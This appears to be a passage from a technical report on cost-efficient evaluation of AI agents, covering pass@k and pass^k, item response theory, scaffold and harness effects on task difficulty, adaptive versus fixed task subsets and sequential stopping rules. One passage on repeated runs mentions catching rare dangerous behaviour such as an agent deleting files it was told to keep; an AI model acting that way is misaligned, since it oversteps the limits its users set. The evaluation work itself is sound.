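Some questions need repeated runs because they are about how much an agent's results vary on the same task. For example, a company that lets an agent issue refunds unattended wants it to succeed every time. An average score of 50% doesn't show how many tasks the agent passes consistently. An agent that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest will succeed in all of five attempts on 50% of tasks, while an agent with a 50% chance of passing each task will do so on only about 3%.

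Evaluators use two measures for this. One, written pass^k, is the chance that all of k attempts succeed, and the other, pass@k, is the chance that at least one does. For a task that the agent passed c times in m runs, the estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. Seven passes in ten runs give a pass^3 of 35/120, or 29%, and a pass@3 of 99%. The evaluator averages these over tasks and needs at least k runs of each.

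One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of tasks on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) but only 15.5% all five times (pass^5). The Devstral-2 agent averaged 63.5%, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Pass@5 is the relevant figure for a buyer who can check the results and retry, and pass^5 is the relevant one for a buyer who can't.

Repeats can also reveal rare dangerous behaviour, such as an agent deleting files it was told to keep. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each data-science prompt about 100 times to map the range of a model's behaviour. If a dangerous behaviour occurs in 1% of runs of a task, 100 runs have a 63% chance of showing it at least once, and about 300 runs have a 95% chance.

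But repeats help only if the evaluator knows which tasks to repeat. Suppose one task in 20 can trigger misbehavior, and the agent misbehaves in 20% of runs on those tasks. One run on each of 100 random tasks has a 63% chance of catching the misbehavior. Twenty runs on each of five random tasks have only a 22% chance, because most sets of five don't include a task that triggers it. Searching widely first and then repeating the suspicious tasks works better.

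### What a repeat reveals about ability

Item response theory assumes that results are independent, and under that assumption five runs of one task provide five times as much information as one run. But an agent may be better or worse at a particular task than its overall ability suggests, perhaps because its model saw the code during training, and every run of that task is affected by the same difference.

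Let ω² be the variance of these task-specific strengths, on the same scale as ability, and let I be the Fisher information the standard model assigns to one run. With a discrimination of 1, r runs of one task give about

1/(ω² + 1/(rI))

Repeated runs of one task can never provide more than 1/ω² of information about ability, however many there are. The table uses tasks with even odds of success and ω² = 1.

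| Runs | Information the standard model claims | One task repeated | Different tasks once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.83 | 4.00 |

After 20 runs of one task, the standard model gives a standard error of 0.45, but the true one is about 1.1. This example assumes that ω² is 1. The true ω² is hard to measure because, as Hardy and colleagues note, leaderboards rarely contain repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and task. Without these runs, nobody can fully separate a lasting strength from luck.

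Repeating a few tasks where the standard model predicts a 50% chance of success would test that model. If it is right, two runs of the same task should disagree half the time. If they nearly always agree, as on most ContractBench tasks, the agent's result on each task is close to fixed and a third run would waste money.

Repeats can still help with calibration. Results from more agents would be better, but an evaluator with 24 reference agents may have no others to run. If agents have no task-specific strengths, running each one five times instead of once on a task of average difficulty would reduce the standard error of the task's estimated difficulty from 0.45 to 0.20. If they do have such strengths, with an ω² of 1, the standard error would fall from about 0.49 to 0.29.

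Repeats can also be the best choice when a benchmark has few cheap, informative tasks. With ω² = 1, the first run of an even-odds task provides 0.20 units of information, and the next three add 0.13, 0.10 and 0.07. Even the fourth run provides more information than a new task that costs the same but that the agent passes 95% of the time, which adds less than 0.05. The fourth run also provides slightly more information per unit of cost than a new even-odds task that costs three times as much. An evaluator who ranks tasks by information per unit of cost can include repeats in the ranking, using these declining values. If the model leaves out ω², repeats become less informative only as the ability estimate changes, and an adaptive test that allows them could spend most of its budget on one cheap task.

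## Whether task parameters carry over to a new scaffold, harness or inference budget

Every calibrated test assumes that a task's difficulty is the same for every agent. But a new agent may be run with different tools, a longer time limit or a stricter grader than the reference agents were. If the new set-up makes some tasks easier but not others, the agent's estimated ability will depend on which tasks it ran. An evaluator who runs the whole benchmark and reports the score avoids this risk, because the score doesn't rely on that assumption.

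### Equal ability, unequal chances

An item shows differential item functioning when two test-takers of equal ability have unequal chances of passing it because they belong to different groups. For example, *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) compares 4,750 American students with 1,016 South African students on a 30-question mechanics test. It rates the difference on a question as high when the two groups' success rates are at least about as far apart as 50% and 74%.

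For agents, the groups are set-ups. In the Rasch model, a term δ measures how much a new set-up changes the log-odds of passing a task:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b + δ

If the change lowers every task's difficulty by the same amount δ, raising the agent's ability θ by δ fits the results equally well, so the old difficulties can still be used. If δ differs between tasks, no single value of θ fits them all.

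Suppose ten tasks have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and an agent with ability 0 passes half of them. Its developer adds a web-search tool that raises the log-odds of passing by 2 on three tasks whose answers are online and has no effect on the other seven. The agent's chance of passing each of those three tasks rises to 88%, and its expected full-benchmark score rises to 61%. Better error recovery might produce the same 61% by raising the log-odds by 0.46 on every task. The table shows the score an evaluator would predict from the old difficulties if the agent passes the expected number of tasks.

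| Tasks run | Predicted score with better error recovery | Predicted score with the web tool |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 61% | 61% |
| The three web tasks | 61% | 88% |
| The other seven | 61% | 50% |

Unequal changes in pass rates don't prove that difficulties have moved. Adding 1 to the log-odds of every task raises a 50% chance to 73% but a 95% chance only to 98%. In the METR data analysed in *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), success on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes rose by 37 percentage points a year among models released after September 2024, while success on tasks of under a minute hardly changed. A Rasch model with fixed difficulties and one rising ability predicts nearly the same pattern, with a rise of 39 points a year on the 15-to-60-minute tasks. Growth was much faster than predicted only on tasks of more than four hours (21 points a year against 13).

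Meng and colleagues couldn't tell whether better models or better scaffolds caused that excess, because newer models nearly always ran with newer scaffolds. When they kept only runs from one scaffold used in both periods, only one newer model remained in the group of longest tasks. They then turned to LiveCodeBench, whose single-turn coding problems need no scaffold. They estimated the abilities of 66 models from the easy and medium problems and held those estimates fixed. On the hard problems, the newer models did better than their abilities predicted, by about 0.40 in log-odds, enough to raise an 18% chance of success to 25%. Difficulties can therefore shift between generations of models even when no scaffold is involved. The estimate assumes that hard problems discriminate as well as the others, and the effect would disappear if they discriminated about a fifth better.

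### Adding a model's ability to a scaffold's

Ge and colleagues, who split an agent's ability into a model term and a scaffold term, still give each task a single difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)))

Under this model, switching to a better scaffold raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task and with every language model. They tested it on held-out pairings of language model and scaffold whose members had each appeared in the training data in some other pairing.

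Their measure is the AUC, the chance that a method assigns a higher probability of success to a run that passed than to one that failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The baseline uses only each task's pass rate among past agents. The "oracle" is a standard item response model fitted to all the results, including those held out for testing.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Additive model | Oracle |
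|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |

The additive model closes at least four fifths of the gap between the baseline and the oracle, so an agent's overall strength is fairly predictable from its parts. But the oracle also gives each task a single difficulty, so it would miss the web tool's effect, and coming close to it can't rule out differential item functioning. The AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions. A method that gave every passing run 51% and every failing run 50% would score a perfect 1, although its probabilities would be useless for predicting a benchmark score.

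For 30 unseen pairings on SWE-bench Verified, the predicted ability differed from the ability estimated on the full benchmark by 0.79 on average, enough to change a 50% chance of solving a task to 69%. With an error that large, the prediction can't replace a test, but it is a reasonable starting point for one.

Ge and colleagues also tried letting some models benefit more than others from a good scaffold, but this didn't improve the AUC. They had little data to detect such differences, since 46 of their 72 scaffolds appeared only once. The method can't handle a new model or a new scaffold, and they warn that model and scaffold abilities may stop being independent as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

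### Where the additive model fails

If a model's ability and a scaffold's effect add together, two models that switch to the same new scaffold must keep their order, apart from chance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a counterexample from SWE-bench Pro, where adding the same search subagent to two otherwise identical set-ups reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

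Johnson and Helm's appendix has a similar case in its list of Terminal-Bench agents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 63% with the Terminus 2 scaffold and 66% with Mux, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 64% with Terminus 2 and 74% with Mux. With five runs on each of 89 tasks, chance alone would rarely make one gain seven points larger than the other. But the submissions may have differed in other settings, such as reasoning effort.

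A small experiment suggests the opposite. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of four TAU-bench scaffolds, ReAct was the worst for all three models. Switching from the best scaffold to ReAct lowered each model's log-odds by between 0.8 and 1.1, about what an additive model would predict. However, the comparison used only 15 tasks, so it could have missed much larger differences between the models.

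These cases matter to someone who wants to predict an agent's ability from its model and scaffold. An evaluator who tests the agent itself estimates a separate θ for that combination, which already includes any effect of how well the model and scaffold work together. The old difficulty estimates become inaccurate only if the scaffold helps more on some tasks than on others.

The most direct evidence on whether task parameters carry over to a new scaffold comes from Hardy and colleagues. Analyzing the nine HAL benchmarks together, they estimate an 84% probability that task-specific differences are larger between scaffolds than between models. They conclude that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. The size of the effect is uncertain because that probability is only moderately high and there is little data on scaffolds.

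Even large differences of this kind may do little harm if they are unrelated to how the evaluator chose the tasks. If a new scaffold shifts difficulties at random with a standard deviation of 0.7, the shifts mostly cancel over 25 tasks with even odds, and the standard error of the ability estimate rises only from 0.40 to 0.42. Shifts that the chosen tasks share are more harmful because they don't cancel. Choosing tasks by information per unit of cost tends to favour short ones. If a new scaffold mainly helps agents keep track of long projects, a test made up of short tasks will miss most of the improvement, and adding more short tasks won't correct the error.

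### Predicting scores for an unfamiliar scaffold

To test their predictions on new scaffolds (which they call harnesses), Johnson and Helm removed every reference agent that had the same scaffold as the agent being predicted. The results were broadly similar to those from leaving out model families. Their blend of item response theory and the map of traces was at least as accurate as either method alone at every number of tasks, though its advantage varied in size. They plotted the errors for new scaffolds but did not give exact figures.

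The trace summaries probably help here because they make it harder to tell which scaffold was used, as well as which model family. With one text encoder, a classifier identified the scaffold 96% of the time from raw traces and 29% of the time from the summaries, compared with 2% by chance.

This is a fairly easy test of a new scaffold. Of the 65 Terminal-Bench agents, eight use Terminus 2 and no other scaffold has more than four. Leaving out any one scaffold therefore keeps at least 57 reference agents on dozens of others, so the quirks of a single scaffold have little effect on the difficulties. In Ndzomga's harder test on HAL, which left only one scaffold to learn from, rankings held up much better than predicted scores.

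Score predictions can be accurate even if the difficulty of individual tasks has changed. If half the tasks became easier and half became harder by the same amount, the average score could stay nearly the same while an adaptive test chose tasks using incorrect difficulty estimates.

### What the harness can change

Even with the same scaffold, the harness's rule for passing a task can change the task's parameters. On Terminal-Bench, Ge and colleagues count a task as passed if the agent succeeds in at least three of five attempts, while Johnson and Helm use one attempt. The table shows how the majority rule changes the chance of passing.

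| Chance of success in one run | Chance of at least three successes in five |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |

The majority rule doesn't change the difficulty of a task with even odds, but it makes the curve around it almost twice as steep. Discriminations estimated with this rule are therefore nearly twice as high as they should be for single runs, and Fisher information, which depends on their square, is up to 3.5 times too high. An evaluator who used them would stop testing far too early. Ge and colleagues repeated one of their experiments counting every attempt separately and found similar AUCs for their predictors, but AUC isn't affected by steepness.

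A stricter grader is more likely to change task difficulty unevenly, because it adds failures only where agents had been passing with faulty work. Some harnesses also include a user simulated by a language model. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for this throughout their comparison. If they had changed it along with the scaffold, a simulated user who explained the problem more clearly could have made some tasks easier regardless of the agent.

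In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments, with the Foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. This report counts context management as part of the scaffold, so most of the 37-point difference may be a scaffold effect. Scoring both runs with difficulties calibrated on the Standard harness would count the whole difference as higher ability. The two overall scores don't show whether the features helped equally in every environment. The 99.9% run also provides almost no information about relative difficulty, because the agent succeeded nearly everywhere.

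### Longer limits can reverse the order of difficulty

A larger inference budget mainly helps on tasks where runs reach the limit, so it will probably help some tasks more than others. Suppose an agent needs a median of 20 steps on a short, hard task and would succeed half the time with no limit. On a longer, easier task, it needs a median of 80 steps and would succeed 80% of the time with no limit. The number of steps on each task is lognormally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in the natural logarithm, and doesn't depend on whether the agent would succeed. The difficulties are the values the Rasch model would assign if this agent's ability is 0.

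| Task | Chance with a 50-step limit | Difficulty | Chance with a 200-step limit | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and hard | 44% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Long and easier | 22% | 1.25 | 70% | −0.84 |

The longer limit reduces the first task's difficulty by 0.25 and the long task's by about 2.1, so the long task, previously the harder of the two, becomes the easier. No single change in ability could account for both shifts. An evaluator who kept the old difficulties would also choose tasks badly, because the long task would look informative only for stronger agents.

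Changing the difficulty alone may not correct this. With a 50-step limit, only 28% of runs on the long task finish in time, so an agent that works at this speed can't pass more often than that, however good its solutions are. The limit acts like the ceiling d in the four-parameter model, but that model gives each task a single ceiling, and here the ceiling would vary with the agent's speed.

If runs rarely reach a limit, relaxing it should leave the task difficulties almost unchanged. The evaluator can check this by counting in the logs how many runs of each task stopped at the limit. The count can be high, as it was for one agent in *SWE-smith*.

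Logs also let the evaluator convert results from a higher step limit to a lower one. If the reference agents ran with a 200-step limit, the evaluator can recalibrate for a 50-step limit without new runs by counting every run that needed more than 50 steps as a failure. Results can't be converted to a higher limit, because nobody knows how the interrupted runs would have ended, so it is worth using a generous limit when collecting calibration data. Even conversion to a lower limit fails if agents know their limit and plan around it, as they could in *AgentTime*, where the instructions told them how long to work.

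### Anchor tasks

Anchor tasks are tasks that agents run under both the old and the new set-up, so that the evaluator can measure how much the difficulties have shifted. If all the difficulties have shifted by about the same amount, the evaluator can keep the old parameters and treat the shift as a change in the agents' ability.

The results alone can't show which tasks changed. In the web-search example, the data would fit equally well if the tool had raised ability by 2 and made the other seven tasks harder by 2. The evaluator therefore has to assume that some tasks, the anchors, didn't change. If all ten are anchors, their average shift is 0.6, which would wrongly make the seven unaffected tasks look harder. The median shift is 0, which is correct here and stays correct as long as most anchors are unaffected. Meng and colleagues' estimate for hard coding problems depended heavily on the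 choice of anchors. Before a small correction for bias, it was 0.72 when they fixed abilities with easy problems alone and 0.32 with medium ones alone.

Measuring a shift that is the same for every task is fairly cheap. With n runs under each set-up, each with a 50% chance of success, the standard error of the shift is √(8/n). Getting it down to 0.3 takes 89 runs under each set-up, or about $255 in total at $1.43 a run, the lowest of the June 2026 prices for SWE-bench Verified. If the old results already exist, the evaluator pays only for the runs under the new set-up.

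Finding out which tasks' parameters shifted costs much more. Estimating one task's shift with a standard error of 0.5 takes 32 runs under each set-up, or about $92. For 50 tasks, the total is nearly $4,600. The runs should also come from several models, since one model may have trouble with the new scaffold on a task that others handle easily.

When many agents have already run under both set-ups, the evaluator can use the Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard check from human testing. It groups agents with similar overall scores and compares their odds of passing a task within each group:

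odds ratio = Σ(AₖDₖ/Nₖ) / Σ(BₖCₖ/Nₖ)

Here Aₖ and Bₖ are the numbers of passes and failures in group k under the new set-up, Cₖ and Dₖ are the corresponding numbers under the old one, and Nₖ is the total of all four. A ratio of 1 means no shift, and the web tool's effect would give a ratio of about 7.4. Testing hundreds of tasks produces false alarms, so the evaluator needs a strict threshold.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) used this test to compare language models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a safety benchmark of 398 items. At a per-item threshold that should flag about 20 items by chance, the test flagged 94. At a strict threshold for the whole set, it flagged 13. Once each type of item had its own score, only one item was still flagged at the strict threshold. These language models had no scaffolds, but the same could happen with agents. If a new tool helps with every task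 that needs web search, it may be better to add a separate ability for web tasks than to give each one a new difficulty.

### Separate parameters or a new calibration

Storing the set-up with the parameters takes almost no effort. The record should include the versions of the scaffold and grader, the available tools, the limits, the rule for passing and any simulated user. A later evaluator can then check whether the parameters fit the planned test before spending money on anchors.

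Keeping separate parameters for each scaffold is harder, because it divides data that are already scarce. In Ge and colleagues' data, most scaffolds would have only one agent to calibrate on. A compromise is to give each task one difficulty shared by all scaffolds, plus a deviation for each scaffold that is pulled towards zero where there is little evidence for it. Hardy and colleagues' Bayesian model treats interactions between tasks and scaffolds this way. The approach needs no extra runs, but it can't estimate how a scaffold differs from the others until agents have used that scaffold on enough tasks.

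Full recalibration means running the reference agents again under the new set-up. With 24 agents and all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, that would cost at least $17,000, and more if some of the agents are expensive. Meng and colleagues note that developers no longer offer the leading models from before September 2024, so rerunning the original agents may not be possible. Recalibration therefore makes sense mainly for a set-up that many later agents will share. If only one agent will use it and the anchors have shifted unevenly, running that agent on the whole benchmark for about $715 is cheaper than working out how each task's parameters changed.

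## Whether adaptive selection beats a fixed subset in practice

A good adaptive test needs accurate task parameters, but they don't guarantee that it will beat a fixed subset. On recorded results, adaptive tests clearly beat random selection. Their lead over a well-chosen fixed subset is smaller and depends on the statistical model and the budget. One team that compared the two approaches on a working product got its lowest errors from an adaptive test but deployed a fixed subset.

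### The direct comparisons

Ge and colleagues compare adaptive selection with random selection, as do Johnson and Helm in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of picking a fixed subset for agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compares adaptive, fixed and random selection. All four studies replay stored results, so none measures how long an adaptive test takes.

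| Study | Benchmark | Agents tested | Target | Budget | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 30 | Ability | 0 to about 40 tasks | 0.79 before any task; random selection needs about 10 tasks to match |
| Johnson and Helm | SWE-bench Verified | 107 | Full-benchmark score | 20 tasks | Random 4.8 points, adaptive 3.4 |
| Johnson and Helm | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65 | Full-benchmark score | 20 tasks | Random 5.2 points, adaptive 3.9 |
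| Aggarwal and colleagues | OSWorld | 9 | Full-benchmark score | 32 of 295 tasks | Random 5.9 points, best fixed subset 4.4 |
| She and Lin | 519 data-analysis questions | 287 runs of one evolving agent | Full-benchmark score | 200 questions | Random 1.8 points, fixed 1.4, adaptive 1.0 |

Ge and colleagues predict an agent's ability from its model and scaffold, then start their adaptive test from that prediction. This head start is worth about ten random tasks, or $14 at the lowest June 2026 price for SWE-bench Verified, and it disappears by about 40 tasks. It comes from the prediction rather than from adaptive selection, so an evaluator could use the same prediction with a fixed subset.

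Johnson and Helm's results are better evidence for choosing tasks by information. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, random selection would need about 40 tasks on SWE-bench and 36 on Terminal-Bench to match the accuracy of 20 chosen adaptively.

But part of this gain doesn't come from adapting. Every agent starts with the same estimated ability, so they all get practically the same first task. On SWE-bench, choosing that task by information instead of at random cut the error from 12.7 points to 8.0. A fixed list of highly informative tasks might achieve much of the gain, but Johnson and Helm don't test one.

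### Why the raw pass rate misleads

Johnson and Helm also report that, on Terminal-Bench, the raw share of tasks passed out of 20 adaptively chosen ones differed from the full-benchmark score by 13.2 points on average, compared with 7.3 for 20 random tasks. Estimating the score with the item response model reduced the adaptive error to 3.9 points. On SWE-bench, the raw share was slightly more accurate with adaptive tasks than with random ones (errors of 7.2 and 8.2 points), so the effect varies between benchmarks.

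Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks (difficulty −2), 30 medium ones (0) and 20 hard ones (2), all with a discrimination of 1. An agent with ability 0 should pass 61% of the 100 tasks, and an agent with ability 2 should pass 86%. An adaptive test gives the weaker agent 20 medium tasks and the stronger agent 20 hard ones. Each passes ten, so both have a raw pass rate of 50%.

The *tinyBenchmarks* formula corrects this. Each agent passed 10 of 20 tasks, which implies an ability of 0 for the weaker agent and 2 for the stronger one. At those abilities, they are expected to pass 51.4 and 75.5 of the other 80 tasks. Adding the ten actual passes gives predicted scores of 61% and 86%.

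But if calibration had wrongly put the medium tasks at −0.5, the weaker agent's predicted score would be 57%. A fixed subset with the same mix of difficulties as the benchmark doesn't need this correction, because its plain average is a reasonable estimate of the score.

### Nine agents on OSWorld

Aggarwal and colleagues wanted a subset with that property. They took OSWorld's 369 desktop tasks, removed 74 that might depend on live websites, and used the results of nine agents on the remaining 295. Their method, energy-based selection, treats two tasks as close together if past agents scored similarly on them. It searches for the subset with the lowest value of

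2 × (average distance from selected tasks to all tasks) − (average distance between selected tasks)

A subset gets a low value if its tasks resemble the benchmark as a whole without duplicating each other. An agent's predicted score is then its average score on those tasks.

Aggarwal and colleagues left out one agent at a time and chose 32 tasks using the other eight. The average error was 4.42 points for energy-based selection, 5.08 for random subsets stratified by difficulty, 5.95 for plain random subsets and 8.08 for a method inspired by item response theory. The last method fits a one-parameter model to the eight agents, and the team doesn't describe it as adaptive. Its poor result is a reason for caution about item response models with very few reference agents, but it isn't evidence against adaptive testing.

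Energy-based selection's lead over stratified random subsets is also fragile. The method's error was 4.36 points with 49 tasks, 2.16 with 50 and 4.21 with 51, so adding or removing one task changed the error by more than the 0.66-point lead. The team chose this method after several rounds of leave-one-out testing, which probably makes its error look smaller than it would be on new agents.

Another of their experiments shows how misleading leave-one-out tests can be. They let a coding agent search for better ways to choose 32 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, using results from six models. Over 34 attempts, the leave-one-out error on those six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the coding agent never received, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

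### A production agent

She and Lin studied an analytics agent that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers keep changing the model, prompts and tools, and evaluate the changes with 519 questions that the company's analysts wrote. An automated grader passes or fails each answer, and a full run takes about three hours. She and Lin had records of 574 runs over 52 days. They calibrated on the 287 runs from the first 28 days and tested on the 287 that followed.

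Their main fixed subset is stratified by difficulty. They fit the one-parameter model to the calibration runs, sort the questions by difficulty, split them into one group for each question in the budget, and take the middle question from each group. To predict the score, they blend the weighted average of the results with the item response prediction, as *tinyBenchmarks* does. Blending makes little difference. With 200 questions, it reduces the error from 1.43 points to 1.40.

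They tried two adaptive tests. One uses the one-parameter model and picks the question with the most Fisher information. The other gives each run several abilities and each question a separate discrimination for each ability. It picks the question with the largest

p(1 − p) · αᵀI⁻¹α

where α lists the question's discriminations and I is the information matrix from the questions run so far. The inverse of I measures how uncertain the ability estimates still are, so the rule, called D-optimality, favours questions about abilities that the test has barely covered. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

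| Questions run | Random | Fixed, stratified | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

The adaptive test with several abilities is the most accurate in every row. The stratified subset needs about 50% more questions to match it (150 instead of 100, or nearly 300 instead of 200). The methods differ less in ranking accuracy. With 200 questions, Kendall's τ is 0.89 for this adaptive test, 0.86 for the stratified subset and 0.83 for random selection.

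When both methods use the one-ability model, the fixed subset does better with up to 150 questions and the adaptive test does better from 200, though at first only slightly. At 50 questions, the adaptive test is worse than random selection. A likely reason is that the agent passes some questions about half the time regardless of which version is running. The one-ability model gives every question the same discrimination, so these questions appear highly informative and the test runs them early. With a separate discrimination for each question, the test can avoid them.

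At larger budgets, choosing questions with nearly even odds of success becomes an advantage. Under the one-parameter model, a question's information, p(1 − p), is also the variance of its result. The adaptive test runs the most informative questions, so the ones it skips have the easiest results to predict, and predicting those results causes little error.

More elaborate fixed subsets didn't do reliably better. She and Lin also grouped questions with similar pass/fail histories and took one from each group. With 50 questions, the error was 2.77 points, about the same as the best adaptive test, but with 200 it was 2.12 points, worse than random selection.

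The evaluator could also skip questions that the agent had nearly always passed or nearly always failed over the previous seven days, and assume the same result. When this left 69% of the questions to run, the error was 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 for a random selection of about the same size. Rankings were much less affected, probably because most of the error was shared across runs. For example, a question that past runs passed 98% of the time counts as a certain pass for every new run, which tends to raise all their scores slightly.

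She and Lin deployed the stratified fixed subset, in sizes of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. The company's system runs questions in parallel, and an adaptive test would have needed extra software to wait for results and update each run's ability estimate. Every run of a fixed subset also has the same questions, so developers know the workload in advance and can see which questions a change broke.

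The subset also worked without recalibration on 299 runs of agents from five other families. With 200 questions, its error on those runs was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random selection. Rankings within a family were less dependable. Among the 51 runs of one family, Spearman's ρ was 0.51 with the subset and 0.62 with random questions. She and Lin didn't repeat this check with the adaptive tests, which rely more heavily on the model.

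### Why the findings differ

The number of reference agents explains much of the disagreement. With pass/fail results from eight agents, each task's pass count is between zero and eight, so the one-parameter model can distinguish at most nine levels of difficulty. Johnson and Helm had up to 107 agents. She and Lin had 287 runs, but these came from versions of one agent, so they give good estimates of question difficulty for that agent and weaker evidence about difficulty for other agents.

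Adaptive selection also gains more when agents differ widely in ability. If every agent is within half a unit of average ability, tasks of average difficulty with a discrimination of 1 give at least 94% of the maximum information for each agent, so adapting can gain almost nothing. For an agent two units from the average, the same tasks give only 42%. She and Lin's random-sampling results imply that the scores of their runs had a standard deviation of roughly eight points, about half that of the SWE-bench leaderboard. Adapting to each agent should therefore help more on a public leaderboard than in comparisons between versions of one product.

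The studies also measure different things. Ge and colleagues predict ability. An ability error of 0.79 changes a 50% chance of success by 19 percentage points, but a 95% chance by only about five. An error in a very strong agent's ability therefore has little effect on its estimated full-benchmark score.

No study compares an adaptive test with a fixed subset chosen by the same information rule and scored with the same model. The best adaptive test in She and Lin differs from their stratified subset in its model, selection rule and use of earlier results, so we can't attribute the 0.37-point gap at 200 questions to adaptivity alone.

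### Running in batches

Choosing tasks in batches keeps most of the speed of parallel runs and gives up little precision.

Suppose an agent's ability is 1.5 units above average and the evaluator has plenty of tasks at every difficulty, all with a discrimination of 1. Run times are lognormal, with a median of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the natural-log scale. Each batch takes as long as its slowest run. The table gives approximate results for 50 tasks.

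| Design | Time | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | 23 hours | 0.29 |
| Five batches of 10 | 6.4 hours | 0.30 |
| Two batches of 25 | 3.5 hours | 0.32 |
| One fixed set of average difficulty | 2.2 hours | 0.37 |

Two batches give more than half of the gain in precision and add little more than an hour. Five batches give nearly all of the gain. For an agent of average ability, all four designs have a standard error of 0.28 or 0.29, and the fixed set is the best choice because it finishes first.

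The most informative tasks in a batch may be near-duplicates, because the rule doesn't compare tasks with each other. Evaluators can limit this by taking only a few tasks from each code repository. They should also include a range of difficulties in the first batch, because they don't yet know which level suits the agent.

A multistage test goes further and uses batches prepared in advance. Every agent first runs the same routing set, and the number of tasks it passes determines whether it then gets an easy, medium or hard set. The SAT, a US college admission test, has used two stages since it became digital. For agents, this design would keep some of the advantages that She and Lin wanted from a fixed subset, because the evaluator can check each set's content and expected cost beforehand and all agents share the routing tasks. None of the four studies tests a multistage design.

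### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when the budget runs out. With parallel runs, the evaluator has to count money that is committed but not yet spent. If ten runs are in progress and each may cost up to $4, the evaluator should hold back $40.

A test can instead stop once its estimate is precise enough, so that it spends less on agents that are easy to measure. The precision should be that of the number the evaluator will report. In the earlier example, both agents' abilities have a standard error of 0.45 after 20 tasks. For a predicted score with discriminations of 1, the standard error is approximately

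√(S²V + S) / N

where V is the variance of the ability estimate, N is the number of tasks in the benchmark, and S is the sum of p(1 − p) over the tasks not run. The S²V term comes from uncertainty about ability, and the lone S from luck on the remaining tasks. This gives 2.7 points for the stronger agent and 5.4 for the weaker one. A rule based on ability would stop both tests at the same time, although one score is twice as uncertain as the other. Both figures also assume that the task parameters are exactly right.

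### Deciding whether an agent is above a threshold

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether an agent can pass a given share of tasks, such as half of a set of hacking tasks. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to answer yes or no. The evaluator picks one success rate clearly below the threshold, p₀, and one clearly above it, p₁. Each pass adds ln(p₁/p₀) to a running total, and each failure adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative. To keep the chances of a wrong yes and a wrong no at 5% each, the test stops with a yes when the total reaches 2.94 and with a no when it reaches −2.94.

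With p₀ = 40% and p₁ = 60%, each pass adds 0.41 and each failure subtracts 0.41. The test therefore stops when the numbers of passes and failures differ by eight. A fixed-length test needs about 65 randomly chosen tasks to achieve the same error rates.

| True success rate | Average number of runs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64 |
| 60% | 37 |
| 70% | 20 |
| 80% | 13 |

The saving is large when the agent is far from the threshold and disappears when the agent is right at it. Some tests of borderline agents would run much longer than 64 tasks, so the evaluator also needs a maximum length and a rule for undecided cases.

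The test can allow a different error rate for each mistake. For a safety threshold, an evaluator might accept a 10% chance of wrongly calling an agent dangerous but only a 1% chance of wrongly clearing it. The test would then call the agent dangerous once it had 6 more passes than failures, but clear it only once it had 12 more failures than passes.

This kind of test also reduces the need for adaptive selection. With an item response model, p₀ and p₁ come from two abilities on either side of the threshold and differ from task to task. The most useful tasks are those informative at the threshold, whatever the agent's ability, so the evaluator can give every agent the same tasks in the same order and adapt only the stopping point.

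*Utilizing Response Times in Computerized Classification Testing* (Sie, Finkelman and colleagues, 2015) added time to this procedure for human exams. This version picks the question with the most information at the threshold per unit of expected time. It stops when the ratio test reaches a decision, when time runs out, or when the candidate is unlikely to finish any remaining question in time. In simulations, it substantially shortened the tests and classified candidates slightly more accurately. An agent evaluator could replace time with money and stop when no remaining task fits the budget.

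When tasks run in parallel, an evaluator should wait for the whole batch to finish before updating the total. Failed runs tend to take longer than successful ones, so the first results contain too many passes. Updating the total as results come in could lead the evaluator to declare an agent above the threshold too early.

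## Whether SWE-bench Lite, Verified and smaller subsets preserve scores and rankings

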